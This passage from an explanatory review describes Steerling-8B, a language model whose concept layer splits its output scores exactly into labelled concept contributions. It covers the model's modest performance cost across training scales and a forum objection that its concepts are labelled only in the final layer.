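Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. They collected more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label text with them, then placed a concept layer between the transformer and its output. This layer expresses the transformer's final representation as a sum of concept directions plus an unlabeled part, so each concept's contribution to the score of every possible word can be calculated exactly. If "baking" has an activation of 2 and its direction has a dot product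 of 1.5 with the output weights for "oven", it adds 3 to the score for "oven". Users can strengthen or suppress a concept by changing its activation.

Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models, but those models used 2 to 16 times more computing power for training, so the gap alone doesn't show how much readability reduces performance. To isolate that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also matched the labelled concepts better. This is the best evidence so far that a capable language model can have a readable part without losing much performance.

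However, the readable part comes very late in the computation. A forum comment on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that only the final hidden states have labels and that the concepts may not have caused the model's decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because changing a concept does change the scores. But an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are activated. If Steerling-8B gives a bad medical answer, a user can see that "infection" contributed to it, but would need the methods from earlier sections to find out why the model activated that concept.
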